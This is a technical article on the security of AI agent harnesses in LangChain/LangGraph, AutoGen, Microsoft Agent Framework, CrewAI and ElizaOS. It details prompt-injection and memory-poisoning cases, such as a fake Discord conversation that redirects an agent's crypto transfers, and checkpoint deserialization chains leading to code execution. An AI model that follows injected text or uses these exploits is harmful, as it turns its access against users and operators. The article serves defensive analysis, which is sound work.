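# Security of AI agent harnesses: poisoned state, tool-call routing and the scope of actions in LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and custom loops

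## How an agent harness turns model output into actions

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open an email, edit a file or move money on its own. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that does such things for it. That software, called the agent harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model requests, stores progress between steps and decides when to stop. LangChain, a company whose toolkits many developers use to build agents, writes this in its documentation as agent = model + harness.

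Definitions of "harness" vary a little. LangChain uses the word for everything around the model's cycle of tool calls, including the prompt and any add-on code that shapes behaviour. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the layer that parses the model's output, executes the chosen tool and appends the result to the next request. For security, the widest definition is the most useful, because researchers have found flaws in all of these parts.

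The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the harness is a natural place to check an agent's actions because every action passes through it. A flaw there is valuable to an attacker for the same reason. Anyone who controls the harness, or just some of the text it passes to the model, may be able to use whatever access the agent has.

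### One turn of the loop

Take an assistant that reads invoices by email and pays them. Its harness offers the model a few tools: list new emails, open an email, look up a supplier, and pay, which takes an account number and an amount. The user makes one request, to pay this week's invoices. The harness then runs something like this:

```
history = [user's request]
repeat:
    context = instructions + tool descriptions + saved notes + history
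    output  = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                     # the task is over
    call = parse(output)                  # e.g. pay(account, amount)
    tool = look_up(call.name)
    if permitted(tool, call.arguments):
        result = tool(call.arguments)     # the money moves here
    else:
        result = "refused"
    add call and result to history
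    save checkpoint(history, saved notes)
```

This repeated cycle is the agent loop. On the first pass, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. This call is for the list of new emails. On the second pass, the model outputs a call to open one of them, and the harness copies the full text of the invoice into the history. The third call is to pay the invoice. Once no invoices are left, the model writes a short summary without a tool call, and the loop ends. LangChain's *create_agent* function builds such a loop. According to its reference page, the loop calls the model with the list of messages, runs any tools the model requested, adds their responses to the list and calls the model again. If the developer sets no other limit, a LangChain agent that keeps requesting tools stops only after 9,999 steps.

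The text of the invoice, which a stranger wrote, stays in the history, so the model reads it again on every later pass. The permission check is also optional. Without it, the assistant pays legitimate invoices exactly as before, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal that the check is missing.

Intermediate state is everything the harness keeps between steps: the message history, tool results, plans, memory and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state from which a run can resume or rewind. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PLANARIAN* that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. Nor does it undo a bank transfer. When a developer replays a run in LangGraph, LangChain's system for agents with saved state, every step after the chosen checkpoint runs again, including calls to outside services (LangChain, *Checkpointers*). An invoice assistant replayed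 from a checkpoint before a payment could therefore pay the same invoice twice.

### The loop as a formula

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, reduce the harness to two functions. With f and g in place of their Greek letters, one turn reads:

```
context  = f(history, stored artifacts)
output   = model(context)
action   = g(output, history, stored artifacts)
history' = history + action + result
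```

The function f selects what the model sees. The function g turns the model's output into an operation, which covers parsing, validating, altering, blocking and asking a person to confirm. Stored artifacts (memory, installed skills and plugins, and tool descriptions) outlast a single task. An action can change them, so f may read what the agent wrote during the previous task.

The formula gives three places to attack.

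**State** is what f reads. State poisoning means placing attacker-chosen content in intermediate state so that it changes a later step. Ruan and colleagues use four attack scenarios. In three of them, the user is honest and the hostile content arrives through something f reads: a web page or email in the history, a memory that an attacker contaminated in an earlier session, or a compromised skill. For the invoice assistant, the poisoned state could be a saved note with the wrong bank account for a regular supplier. The agent can keep acting on the note long after the email that planted it is gone.

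Loading saved state from disk can be dangerous because it involves deserialization, which turns stored bytes back into program objects. Some formats hold only plain values such as numbers, text and lists. Others, such as Python's built-in pickle format, allow arbitrary objects, and rebuilding such an object can run code. A plain-text format can also be unsafe, since a string in the file may name a piece of code for the program to load. For example, checkpoints in CrewAI, another agent toolkit, record a callback (a function to run when, say, a task finishes) as the name of that function, and restoring the checkpoint means importing the code under that name. CrewAI therefore refuses by default to restore a checkpoint that names a callback. A developer can switch the import on, but the documentation advises doing so only for trusted files.

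Ruan and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot modify the harness. Unsafe deserialization breaks that assumption because the attacker's code runs inside the harness while it loads the file. This happens before the model produces any output, so training the model does not help.

**Tool-call routing**, or dispatch, is how g decides which function, program or other agent carries out a tool call. In the pseudocode it is a one-line lookup by name, but real harnesses do more. A call may go to a function in the same program, to a remote server over the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common interface between agents and outside tools), or to a different agent. Because g takes the history and the stored artifacts as inputs alongside the model's output, an attacker who changes a tool's description, or a message that the router inspects, can redirect a call even if the model behaves correctly.

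**The action space, which is what g can produce.** This is the set of all tool-and-argument pairs that the harness would execute if asked:

```
action space = { g(output, history, stored artifacts) : for every possible output }
```

An agent's action space is the set of actions the harness could take across every possible model output. It includes outputs that a well-trained model would hardly ever produce, such as a request to send the company's balance to a stranger, because an attacker who writes part of the context can influence the output, and nobody can confidently bound that influence. Whatever the model outputs, the harness does nothing outside this set. If the assistant's payment tool accepts any account and any amount, the set contains every transfer the bank would honour. Suppose the developer replaces it with a tool that takes only an invoice number. The harness then fetches the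 account from a supplier register that the agent cannot edit and checks the amount against a purchase order. The assistant can still pay the wrong invoice, or pay at the wrong time, but it can no longer pay an account outside the register.

Scoping means using code outside the model to limit an agent's actions to those the task needs, as Progent and CaMeL do. It is hardest for a computer-use agent, which acts through screenshots, mouse and keyboard instead of a fixed list of tools. Combinations of tools also matter. The Frontier Model Forum's brief repeats a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta": the risk of leaks rises sharply when one agent can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. The invoice assistant can do all three. Letting it send only to approved recipients would remove much of the danger, but also some of its usefulness.

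A successful attack on the model does not by itself cause harm. Fu and colleagues distinguish between persuading the model to attempt a risky action, executing that action, and the harmful consequence. In their example, an agent editing a document runs a script with an innocent name. The script secretly creates a directory without authorization, and a later cleanup step removes the directory. The log shows only that the script ran, and the final state of the machine looks clean, so an evaluator who checks only those two would call the run secure. The attack success rate, the share of test attempts that reach the attacker's goal, depends a good deal on which of these events the testers counted and how closely they watched.

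### Why an invoice can act as an order

Prompt injection is text in a model's input data that the model follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the user supplies the text. Indirect injection happens when the agent fetches the text from a web page, document or tool result while doing its assigned task. The Frontier Model Forum describes a case similar to the invoice assistant, in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the agent that reads it collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker.

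A model may follow instructions in an email because everything reaches it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this sequence includes system instructions, user requests, retrieved pages and even the model's own reasoning. Only role tags divide it, labelling one stretch as the user's and another as a tool's output. The model learns in training to give these tags weight, but nothing forces it to. An injection in a web page can succeed because the model mistakes the page for the user's words, or because it recognises the page as data but follows the instructions anyway. An observer cannot tell which happened from the output alone. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that the first of these, role confusion, predicts how well injections work, both in an attack they built as a diagnostic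 and in standard attacks on agents.

Language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, so they lack the defence that works against SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the values as commands. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that detection, training and marking of untrusted text are all attempts to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that has none internally. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in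 the way SQL injection can be.

The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 note by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission named the system's billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Likewise, the sender of an invoice has no right to order a transfer, but the assistant does. The classic remedy is to check each request against the rights of whoever made it. This is difficult with a language model because a tool call carries no record of which part of the context caused it. The Record, a security news site, also reports a warning that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models.

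Ruan and colleagues sort defences by the two functions, f and g. For f, a harness can mark untrusted text, withhold information the task does not need, or scan for injected instructions. For g, it can have a second model review each tool call, enforce least privilege, or run tools in isolation. They also built a system that uses a language model to revise these defences after each failure, and tested it on AgentCanary, a benchmark of attacks on agents in working environments. Attack success fell to 1.0% for indirect prompt injection, 6.7% for memory poisoning, 10.2% for poisoned skills and 15.4% for direct injection, compared with 13% to 66% for hand-built defences. The agents still completed over 90% of their ordinary tasks.

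A 1% attack success rate is not safe for a system that strangers can write to as often as they like. If each hostile email succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and a hundred emails, that is about 63%. This figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a benchmark average over many attacks is not the success rate of any single one. This accumulation of risk explains why the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits on tools and actions that no text in the context can override.

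### What the frameworks store and who picks the next step

A framework is a set of ready-made components for building harnesses. The main frameworks differ in what they keep between steps and in what determines the next step, so the attacks described on the previous pages affect different parts of each. The table draws on documentation from LangChain and Microsoft, and on CrewAI's *Processes*.

| Framework | What it keeps | What picks the next step | Status in late 2026 |
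|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with LangGraph | A checkpoint after each step of the graph; a separate store for facts shared between conversations | Edges that the developer drew, plus the model's choice of tools | Current |
| AutoGen | Each agent's message history; no built-in checkpoints for teams | A fixed rota, conditions on message text, or a model acting as orchestrator | Maintenance only |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Conversation sessions; checkpoints of whole workflows | Typed connections between steps, or an orchestrator | Current; successor to AutoGen |
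| CrewAI | Task outputs and agent memory; optional checkpoints | A fixed task order, or a manager model | Current |
| Custom loop | Whatever its developer writes to disk | Usually the model alone | Varies |

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as calling the model or running tools, and whose edges connect those steps. LangChain's *create_agent* builds its loop on LangGraph. A LangGraph checkpoint holds the state's current values and the names of the nodes due to run next. A program with write access to the saved state has some control over routing, because it can edit the state and specify which node the edit should appear to come from, which changes which node runs next.

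AutoGen began at Microsoft Research as a toolkit for teams of agents that exchange messages. In its group chats, every participant receives every message, and a nested team also receives the outer team's messages. An orchestrator, the agent or code that decides which agent acts next, may itself be a language model that reads this shared conversation. Even when the developer defines a fixed graph, message text can affect which agent acts next. In the AutoGen example in Microsoft's migration guide, a draft moves from reviewer to editor if the reviewer's message contains the word for approval. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a payment system it would let anyone who can influence the reviewer's wording influence the route.

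Microsoft introduced the Agent Framework in October 2025 to unite AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other agent toolkit, and announced version 1.0 on April 3, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The newer framework sends typed messages along specific connections and no longer broadcasts them to all agents in a workflow. At the end of each round, it can save a checkpoint with the state of every component, the messages still in transit and any unanswered requests. These checkpoints provide the recovery that AutoGen teams lacked, but they also contain more data for attackers to tamper with.

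It is not entirely clear whether flaws in AutoGen will still be fixed. When Microsoft introduced its successor, Agent Framework, it said AutoGen would keep receiving bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. *AutoGen*'s project page now describes it as "community managed going forward", with no new features. Companies that still run it should probably not count on quick fixes.

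CrewAI organises agents into a crew, in which each agent has a role and a goal, and the developer writes a list of tasks. In the sequential process, the tasks run in a fixed order and the output of one becomes context for the next. In the hierarchical process, a manager model assigns tasks and reviews the results. CrewAI's *Collaboration* explains that an agent with delegation switched on gets one tool for assigning work to a colleague and another for asking questions, so an agent that receives hostile text may pass it to another agent as an ordinary task. Restoring a CrewAI checkpoint rebuilds the crew from the file but does not restore guardrails that the developer wrote as functions, so a crew that resumes after a crash can be running without a check it had before.

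Many of the best-known agents use none of these kits. Guo and colleagues distinguish general harnesses like LangChain and AutoGen from specialised ones, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex or the personal assistant OpenClaw. The loop in a custom harness may be barely longer than the pseudocode above, and its memory may be an ordinary text file, which avoids most deserialization problems but doesn't protect against false content.

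### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Reports of software flaws use two labels. One is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies a single publicly disclosed flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Authorised organisations, including many software vendors, assign these numbers so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The number does not indicate how severe the flaw is.

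The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. The base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can exploit it over the network without an account, special conditions or action by a user, and it causes severe damage of all three kinds within the affected component. If the attacker first needs an ordinary user account, the same flaw scores 8.8. Version 4.0 calculates scores differently, so comparing two scores requires knowing which version produced each.

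The CVSS base score leaves out how likely an attack is, how many systems run the affected code and what a particular system is connected to. The last omission matters a lot for agents, because a flaw in a framework has the same published base score whether the agent built on it reports the weather or pays invoices. CVSS does let an organisation adjust the score for its own circumstances. The base score also does not include an attack's success rate. An exploit that depends on the model following an injected instruction may work nine times in ten on one model and almost never on another. Some attacks on agents never receive a CVE number, typically when the weakness lies in how the model reads text and no vendor has a particular line of code to correct.

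## LangGraph and LangChain: saved state that runs as code

LangGraph saves the result of every step so that an invoice assistant that crashes halfway through the week's payments doesn't have to start again from the first invoice. It passes each result to a checkpointer, which writes checkpoints to a database and reads them back. Between November 2025 and June 2026, LangGraph's maintainers published a series of advisories about how checkpoints are read back. In each case, an attacker who could influence the saved data might be able to run code on the server when the agent loaded that data.

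### What a checkpointer writes

LangGraph can keep its checkpoints in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file. *From SQLi to RCE* (2026), by Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Check Point, shows the table's layout. Each checkpoint is one row. The row identifies the thread (one conversation or run), the checkpoint and its parent, so that LangGraph can follow a run backwards. It also holds the saved state as a block of bytes, a short label giving the format of those bytes, and metadata such as the user's name and the step number.

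When LangGraph loads a row, the restored state has to behave like the original, which contains more than text. In the invoice assistant, an amount may be a decimal number, a due date may be a date object, and each message is an instance of a Python class. JSON, the usual text format for data, has no type for dates or Python classes, so LangGraph's default serializer (the code that converts state to bytes and back) stores the type's name next to the value. On loading, it looks up the name and calls whatever it finds there to rebuild the object. Most of the flaws below depend on who can choose that name.

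LangGraph reads the format label from the same row as the data and uses it to pick the decoder, so anyone who can supply a row can also control that choice. The decoders handle JSON, a compact binary format called msgpack, and pickle, which LangGraph disables by default for checkpoints.

### From a history filter to a command on the server

LangGraph's function *get_state_history()* returns a run's past checkpoints and accepts a filter on their metadata. Suppose the company adds a history page to its invoice assistant, where clerks can search by user or by step. The page sends a filter made of keys (the fields to search) and values (what to look for), and the SQLite checkpointer turns it into a database query. In outline, the old code did this:

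```
for each key, value in filter:
    add to query: "metadata field '" + key + "' = ?"   # key becomes query text
    send value separately                              # value stays data
```

In CVE-2025-67644, the values had the standard protection against SQL injection but the keys did not, perhaps because the developers expected keys to come only from a programmer. A quotation mark in a key can end the quoted field name early, and the database then interprets the rest of the key as part of the command. Fixing this requires protecting the keys too, for instance by accepting only field names made of harmless characters.

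An attacker could use this flaw to make the database return a checkpoint that LangGraph had never saved. SQL lets one query append the results of another, and the attacker could write the second query to return any values they chose. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) points out that the false checkpoint appeared only in the query's results, not in the stored table. Restricting the database account to read-only access would therefore not have prevented the attack, and an investigator who later inspected the table would have found nothing odd.

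LangGraph then decoded the false row like any other. Msgpack by itself holds only plain values, but it lets programs define extension types, and LangGraph had defined some for Python objects. For one of them, the decoder did roughly this:

```
rebuild(module, name, argument):
    return import(module).name(argument)
```

For a saved amount, the module is Python's decimal library, the name is its Decimal type and the argument is the digits. The decoder did not check that the name belonged to a type the application would have saved, or that it was a type at all, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-28277. Python's standard library contains functions that pass their argument to the operating system as a command. A row that named one of them would run the command as soon as LangGraph loaded it, with all the rights of the server process. Together the two flaws allowed remote code execution, meaning that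 an attacker could run commands of their choice on someone else's machine, without involving the language model.

The chain worked only if the company hosted LangGraph itself, used the SQLite checkpointer, made *get_state_history()* reachable from outside and let users control the filter. LangChain's own hosting service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. Porat puts LangGraph's downloads at more than 50 million a month, but that is a poor guide to how many servers were open to this attack, because one server can account for many downloads and history pages that let users choose any filter key are probably uncommon.

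The query flaw was serious even without the decoder. TechRadar's *'Each vulnerability exposes a different class of enterprise data'*, on three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph, lists conversation histories among the data at risk, along with files and secrets. (The files were exposed by a path traversal flaw, which lets a caller reach outside the folder a program is meant to use.)

Porat found the same mistake with filter keys in the checkpointer for Redis, a data store that many web services use for fast access. That flaw, CVE-2026-27022, had the same preconditions, but Porat demonstrated code execution only through SQLite. Check Point also found places where the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers pasted numbers, such as the limit on results, directly into queries. This is risky because Python does not enforce declared types, so text can arrive where the code expects a number. LangChain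 changed these queries to send the numbers separately.

Check Point reported all three numbered flaws on November 19, 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite query on December 10 in *langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite* 3.0.1, which was enough to break the chain. The Redis fix followed on February 20, 2026, in *langgraph-checkpoint-redis* 1.0.2, and the msgpack fix on March 5. By the time Check Point published its account on June 11, other researchers had independently found both parts of the SQLite chain.

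### A patch that is off by default

Public records conflict on whether a patch for the msgpack flaw exists. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, still includes the sentence "No known patch is public", though it was last modified on October 28, 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) lists *langgraph* 1.0.10 as the fixed version, and so does the maintainers' advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) reproduces in full.

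The timestamps probably explain the difference. The OSV entry dates from 19:10 UTC on March 5, and GitHub published the reviewed advisory with the fixed version at 20:19 that evening. Apparently the sentence went out of date within about an hour and nobody corrected it.

Installing the patch is not enough to close the hole. Version 1.0.10 gave the decoder a list of permitted types and a strict mode that enforces it. Unless the operator turns strict mode on, the decoder logs a warning about an unlisted type and then rebuilds the object anyway, so it will still call the function an attacker names. LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*, the reference page for the setting, describes the same default. A dependency scanner compares version numbers, so it will report an upgraded server as fixed even if strict mode is off.

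Strict mode seems well designed. Its built-in list covers types such as dates, decimals, unique identifiers and file paths. When the developer assembles the graph, LangGraph also adds the types declared for its state, so the invoice assistant's own Invoice class would normally be included automatically. According to the advisory at GCVE, two gaps remain. Some checkpointers cannot accept such a list, and LangGraph may then skip enforcement with a warning. A custom decoding function can also bypass the list. The maintainers don't explain why strict mode is optional, but they mention incompatibilities. An application that saves undeclared types could fail to reload its old checkpoints.

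### The other decoders

The msgpack flaw is one of four flaws that could make LangGraph run code while loading its own saved data. The table lists them in order of publication. The first score uses CVSS 4.0 and the others use CVSS 3.1.

| Flaw | Unsafe part | What an attacker needed | Published | Fixed in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | JSON checkpoints | An application that saved the attacker's data | November 5, 2025 | *langgraph-checkpoint* 3.0.0 | 7.4 |
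| CVE-2026-27794 | Pickle entries in caches | Write access to the cache | February 25, 2026 | *langgraph-checkpoint* 4.0.0 | 6.6 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Msgpack checkpoints | Write access to the checkpoints, or a second flaw that supplies a row | March 5, 2026 | *langgraph* 1.0.10, in strict mode | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-48775 | JSON checkpoints again | Write access to the checkpoints | June 25, 2026 | *langgraph-checkpoint* 4.1.1 | 6.8 |

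The oldest of the four flaws was the easiest to exploit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1527* (2026) explains that the serializer tried msgpack first and fell back to JSON if msgpack failed, as it could on invalid Unicode text. In JSON mode, the loader treated any dictionary (a set of labelled values) of a certain shape as a description of an object to rebuild, and called whichever function the dictionary named. If an application saved what its users sent, an attacker could exploit this without access to the database. They could send such a dictionary, trigger the fallback, and wait for the next message in the conversation to make LangGraph load the checkpoint. Version 3.0.0 restricted the names to an approved list and stopped writing new checkpoints in JSON.

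The cache flaw had stricter preconditions. LangGraph can cache the result of a step to avoid repeating the work. Caches still used pickle as a fallback for values that msgpack could not handle, even though it was switched off for checkpoints. According to OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026), an application was at risk only if its developer had enabled caching, had chosen at least one step to cache, and kept the cache somewhere an attacker could write, such as a shared Redis server with no password. Researchers at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative found the flaw. Version 4.0.0 turned the fallback off.

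The two JSON entries in the table appear to contradict Porat, who dismisses JSON because it "does not lead to code execution". It did before version 3.0.0, but LangChain had published that flaw on November 5, 2025, as OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) records, two weeks before Check Point sent in its report. Porat gives no version for the remark, which most likely describes the JSON decoder after the approved list was added.

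The remark was too generous even for those later versions. On June 25, 2026, two weeks after Check Point's post, the maintainers disclosed that JSON checkpoints could still rebuild objects the application did not expect, possibly running code (GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) gives the date). All versions up to 4.1.0 were affected. Version 4.1.1 rebuilds an object only through its class's ordinary constructor, the function that normally creates it, and no longer through alternatives named in the file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) notes a minor side effect, that some checkpoints from before October 2025 now come back as plain dictionaries. The maintainers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw, but the JSON path can't be assumed harmless in versions before 4.1.1.

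### LangGrinch: model output that reloads as an object

On December 4, 2025, about two weeks after reporting the LangGraph flaws, Porat reported a related one in *langchain-core*, the library underneath LangChain's agents. He named it LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664). It was in the code that saves data, while the LangGraph flaws were in the code that loads it.

LangChain saves each of its objects as a dictionary containing the reserved key "lc", which marks it for the loader to rebuild as an object. Ordinary data can contain a dictionary with the same key, so the saving code should escape it by marking it as plain data. The functions *dumps()* and *dumpd()* did not do this, according to the maintainers' advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025). As a result, the loader could not distinguish the imitation from a real LangChain object.

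An outsider could get such a dictionary into the saved data through the model. Shahar Tal, who worked on the research with Porat, describes the method in a Claroty podcast, *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. They asked an agent to call a tool, which could be completely harmless, with parameters they supplied. The request looked fairly innocent, so a filter that searches for malicious instructions might not block it. The harness saved the tool call in the agent's history. When it later loaded the history, it turned the parameters into an object the attacker had chosen.

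Tool parameters may not be the only way to reach LangChain's loader. insidejob's *LangChain Core serialization injection allows arbitrary code execution* describes two fields of extra information that LangChain attaches to a model's response and reloads while streaming the answer. If that is right, text hidden in an invoice could influence the model's response and so reach the loader, even if the user asks for nothing unusual.

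Accounts of the damage differ. Tal and insidejob call it remote code execution. The official record, OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), describes the extraction of secrets, such as the password an agent uses for another service. It gives a critical score of 9.3, with a high impact on confidentiality, a low one on integrity and none on availability. An attacker who can run commands can usually alter or delete things too, so whoever set the score evidently did not regard code execution as the normal outcome. SiliconANGLE's *Critical 'LangGrinch' vulnerability in langchain-core puts AI agent secrets at risk* (2025) treats theft of secrets as the main danger and code execution as possible under certain conditions, which seems the safest reading. Even without code execution, the flaw is serious for an invoice assistant, whose secrets might include its bank credentials. LangChain fixed it in versions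 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, and the record became public on December 23, 2025.

### Microsoft Agent Framework: one user plants, another rewinds

Porat and Tal presented eleven flaws in six agent frameworks at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, 2026. One was in the checkpoints of Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen. According to morphic, which draws on a report in The Register, one user's injected content placed a malicious payload in the checkpoint data. When a different user later rewound a session, the framework loaded the old state and the payload ran on the server.

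As with LangGrinch, the attacker did not have to break into the framework's checkpoint store, because the framework itself stored the payload. The delay would also make such an attack hard to investigate, because the suspicious event happens when an innocent employee rewinds a session, possibly long after the attacker has gone.

Microsoft hardened the framework and paid a $10,000 bounty. It issued no CVE number because the framework was not yet generally available when the researchers reported the problem. Companies that had built on the preview therefore had no identifier for their scanning tools to look for, though a flaw in a preview version probably reached few production systems.

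According to Tal, Microsoft reworked its whole serialization method in response. Its Python framework still uses pickle for objects that JSON cannot hold, but with a restricted loader. The loader accepts a set of safe Python types, the framework's own types and any that the developer lists, according to Microsoft's documentation. Loading anything else fails with an error. This is stricter than LangGraph's default, which logs a warning and continues. The restriction came later to the storage option for Cosmos, Microsoft's cloud database. A Microsoft change log shows that it was added after version 1.0.1 of April 9, 2026. Microsoft marked this as a breaking change because applications that save their own types now have to list them.

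### How much a decoder flaw matters by itself

LangGraph's maintainers classify the msgpack flaw as a "post-exploitation" issue. An attacker must first be able to alter saved checkpoints, and in most deployments, they write, "that prerequisite already implies a serious incident". They have a point. Someone who can edit an agent's checkpoints can already rewrite its history and change which step runs next. The maintainers had seen no evidence of real attacks, and both published scores for the flaw assume an attacker with high privileges. (The score is 6.8 in most records and 7.2 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026), which assumes that the attack can come from anywhere on the network.)

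An attacker who can run code can still do a good deal more than one who can only edit checkpoints. The maintainers acknowledge in the same advisory that running code can expose cloud credentials and give access to other systems the server can reach. An attacker who edits the invoice assistant's checkpoints may get it to pay the wrong invoice, but if the payment tool accepts only registered suppliers, the money cannot go to the attacker's own account. An attacker who runs code inside the harness can skip the tool and use the bank credentials directly.

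Porat answers the maintainers by pointing to the chain of flaws, in which a second flaw let an attacker supply the false checkpoint using only a search filter. The March advisory's statement that LangGraph "is not aware of a practical exploitation path in existing deployments today" therefore looks odd, because Check Point had reported both halves of such a path on the same day in November. The statement can be defended if "existing deployments" means those that had installed the December fix for SQLite. But the path was open at any company that hadn't installed the fix and had the kind of history page described above.

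The researchers have the better argument, and the chain is only part of the reason. In the first JSON flaw, LangGrinch and the Microsoft case, the attacker didn't need write access to the store. The harness wrote the attacker's data there, because agents routinely save what they read and what the model outputs. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker needs write access to the database in most software, but sending an email is often enough when an agent reads mail from strangers. The maintainers' view holds up better for the cache flaw and the JSON flaw of June 2026, where nobody has shown an attack that works without first having access to storage.

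### Safer ways to load saved state

The most thorough remedy is a data-only format, whose decoder can produce only numbers, text, lists and dictionaries. The invoice assistant would save an amount as text, and its own code for that field would convert the text back into a decimal number. A tampered file could then cause a wrong amount or an error message, but it could not make the decoder call a function. However, developers have to write and maintain these conversions, which LangGraph's serializer was meant to do for them.

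A list of permitted types keeps most of the convenience. The loader compares each name in the file with the list before it imports anything:

```
rebuild(module, name, argument):
    if (module, name) is not on the list: refuse
    return import(module).name(argument)
```

An allowlist is safe only if none of the types it admits can do harm when an attacker chooses the arguments. LangGraph's strict mode matches exact names, while Microsoft's default admits all of the framework's own types, so every one of those types has to be safe. The allowlist also has to cover every decoder. LangGraph restricted JSON in version 3.0.0, then dealt with msgpack, the pickle fallback in its caches and a remaining part of the JSON path over the following eight months.

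An integrity check works differently, by testing where a checkpoint came from. When the harness saves a checkpoint, it computes a tag with a secret key that it keeps outside the database:

```
tag = MAC(key, thread id + checkpoint id + format label + saved bytes)
```

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. Before decoding a row, the harness recomputes the tag and rejects the row if the result differs from the stored tag. This would have stopped Porat's false checkpoint, since the attacker could fill in every column except a valid tag. Because the tag covers the thread and the format label, an attacker also cannot move a genuine checkpoint into someone else's conversation or send its bytes to a different decoder. LangChain offers a serializer that encrypts checkpoints, but encryption gives the same protection only if the method also detects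 tampering and the loader rejects unencrypted rows.

The tag would not have stopped the first JSON flaw, LangGrinch or the Microsoft attack, because in those cases the harness saved the attacker's data and would have given it a valid tag. Integrity checks therefore supplement a safe decoder but cannot replace one. Neither measure helps if a checkpoint contains only false plain text, as in the attacks on the memories of Claude Code and ElizaOS, where the model treats the stored text as true.

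## Claude Code and ElizaOS: false memories that steer later sessions

Memory poisoning is a form of state poisoning in which an attacker plants content in the memory an agent keeps from one session to the next. For example, an attacker could add a false line to the invoice assistant's notes that gives a new bank account for a paper supplier. The line is ordinary text, so it loads without an error and no decoder calls a function that the attacker chose. If the model relies on it and the payment tool accepts any account, the supplier's next payment goes to the attacker.

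### How a stranger's text becomes a memory

The content of a false memory often arrives in a tool result. The agent opens an email, the text enters the history, and the model outputs a tool call that saves part of it as a note. An agent meant to learn from its mail has to be able to do this, so there is no obvious reason for the harness to block the call. A shared store can make planting a false memory even easier. ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, saves its conversations with all users in one database, so anyone who can message the agent can add to its memory. If the memory is a file on disk, any program running with the user's rights can edit it, even while the agent is switched off.

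OpenClaw loads its core memory files at the start of every session. Other agents search a vector database and load only the entries close in meaning to the current request. A poisoned entry in such a database may do nothing for weeks, until a request matches it.

By the time an entry comes back, it has usually lost its origin. When the agent first read the email, a tag marked the text as tool output, and the sender's address stood next to it. The note contains only the claim, and it now appears among the agent's instructions or past conversations, where the model normally finds text that the user wrote or approved. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, divide an agent's context into four parts, which makes the move easy to see:

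```
session 1: context = (prompt, data + attacker's text, knowledge, history)
session 2: context = (prompt, data, knowledge, history + attacker's text)
```

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) compare this with cross-site scripting, an attack that gets hostile code into a web page. "Reflected" code runs once, for a person who follows a bad link, while "stored" code is saved in the site's database and runs for every visitor.

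### ElizaOS: a message on Discord, a payment on X

Patlan and colleagues began with ordinary prompt injection. They gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an account on X, then replied to one of its posts with a request for a transfer. The agent sent the money, first in test currency and then in real cryptocurrency. ElizaOS keeps the wallet's keys in the plugin that makes transfers, where the model can't read them. The model therefore can't leak a key, but it can still use the plugin to make a transfer. The researchers stopped the attack by wrapping text from X in tags that marked it as data and telling the model not to act on instructions inside the tags.

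It did not stop an attack through memory. The researchers sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord, written to look like several turns of an earlier conversation in which the agent had agreed to send all transfers to one address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered it, and ElizaOS stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer to a different address, the agent sent the money (test currency this time) to the attacker's address. The request on X was genuine, so a filter on incoming posts would not have flagged it.

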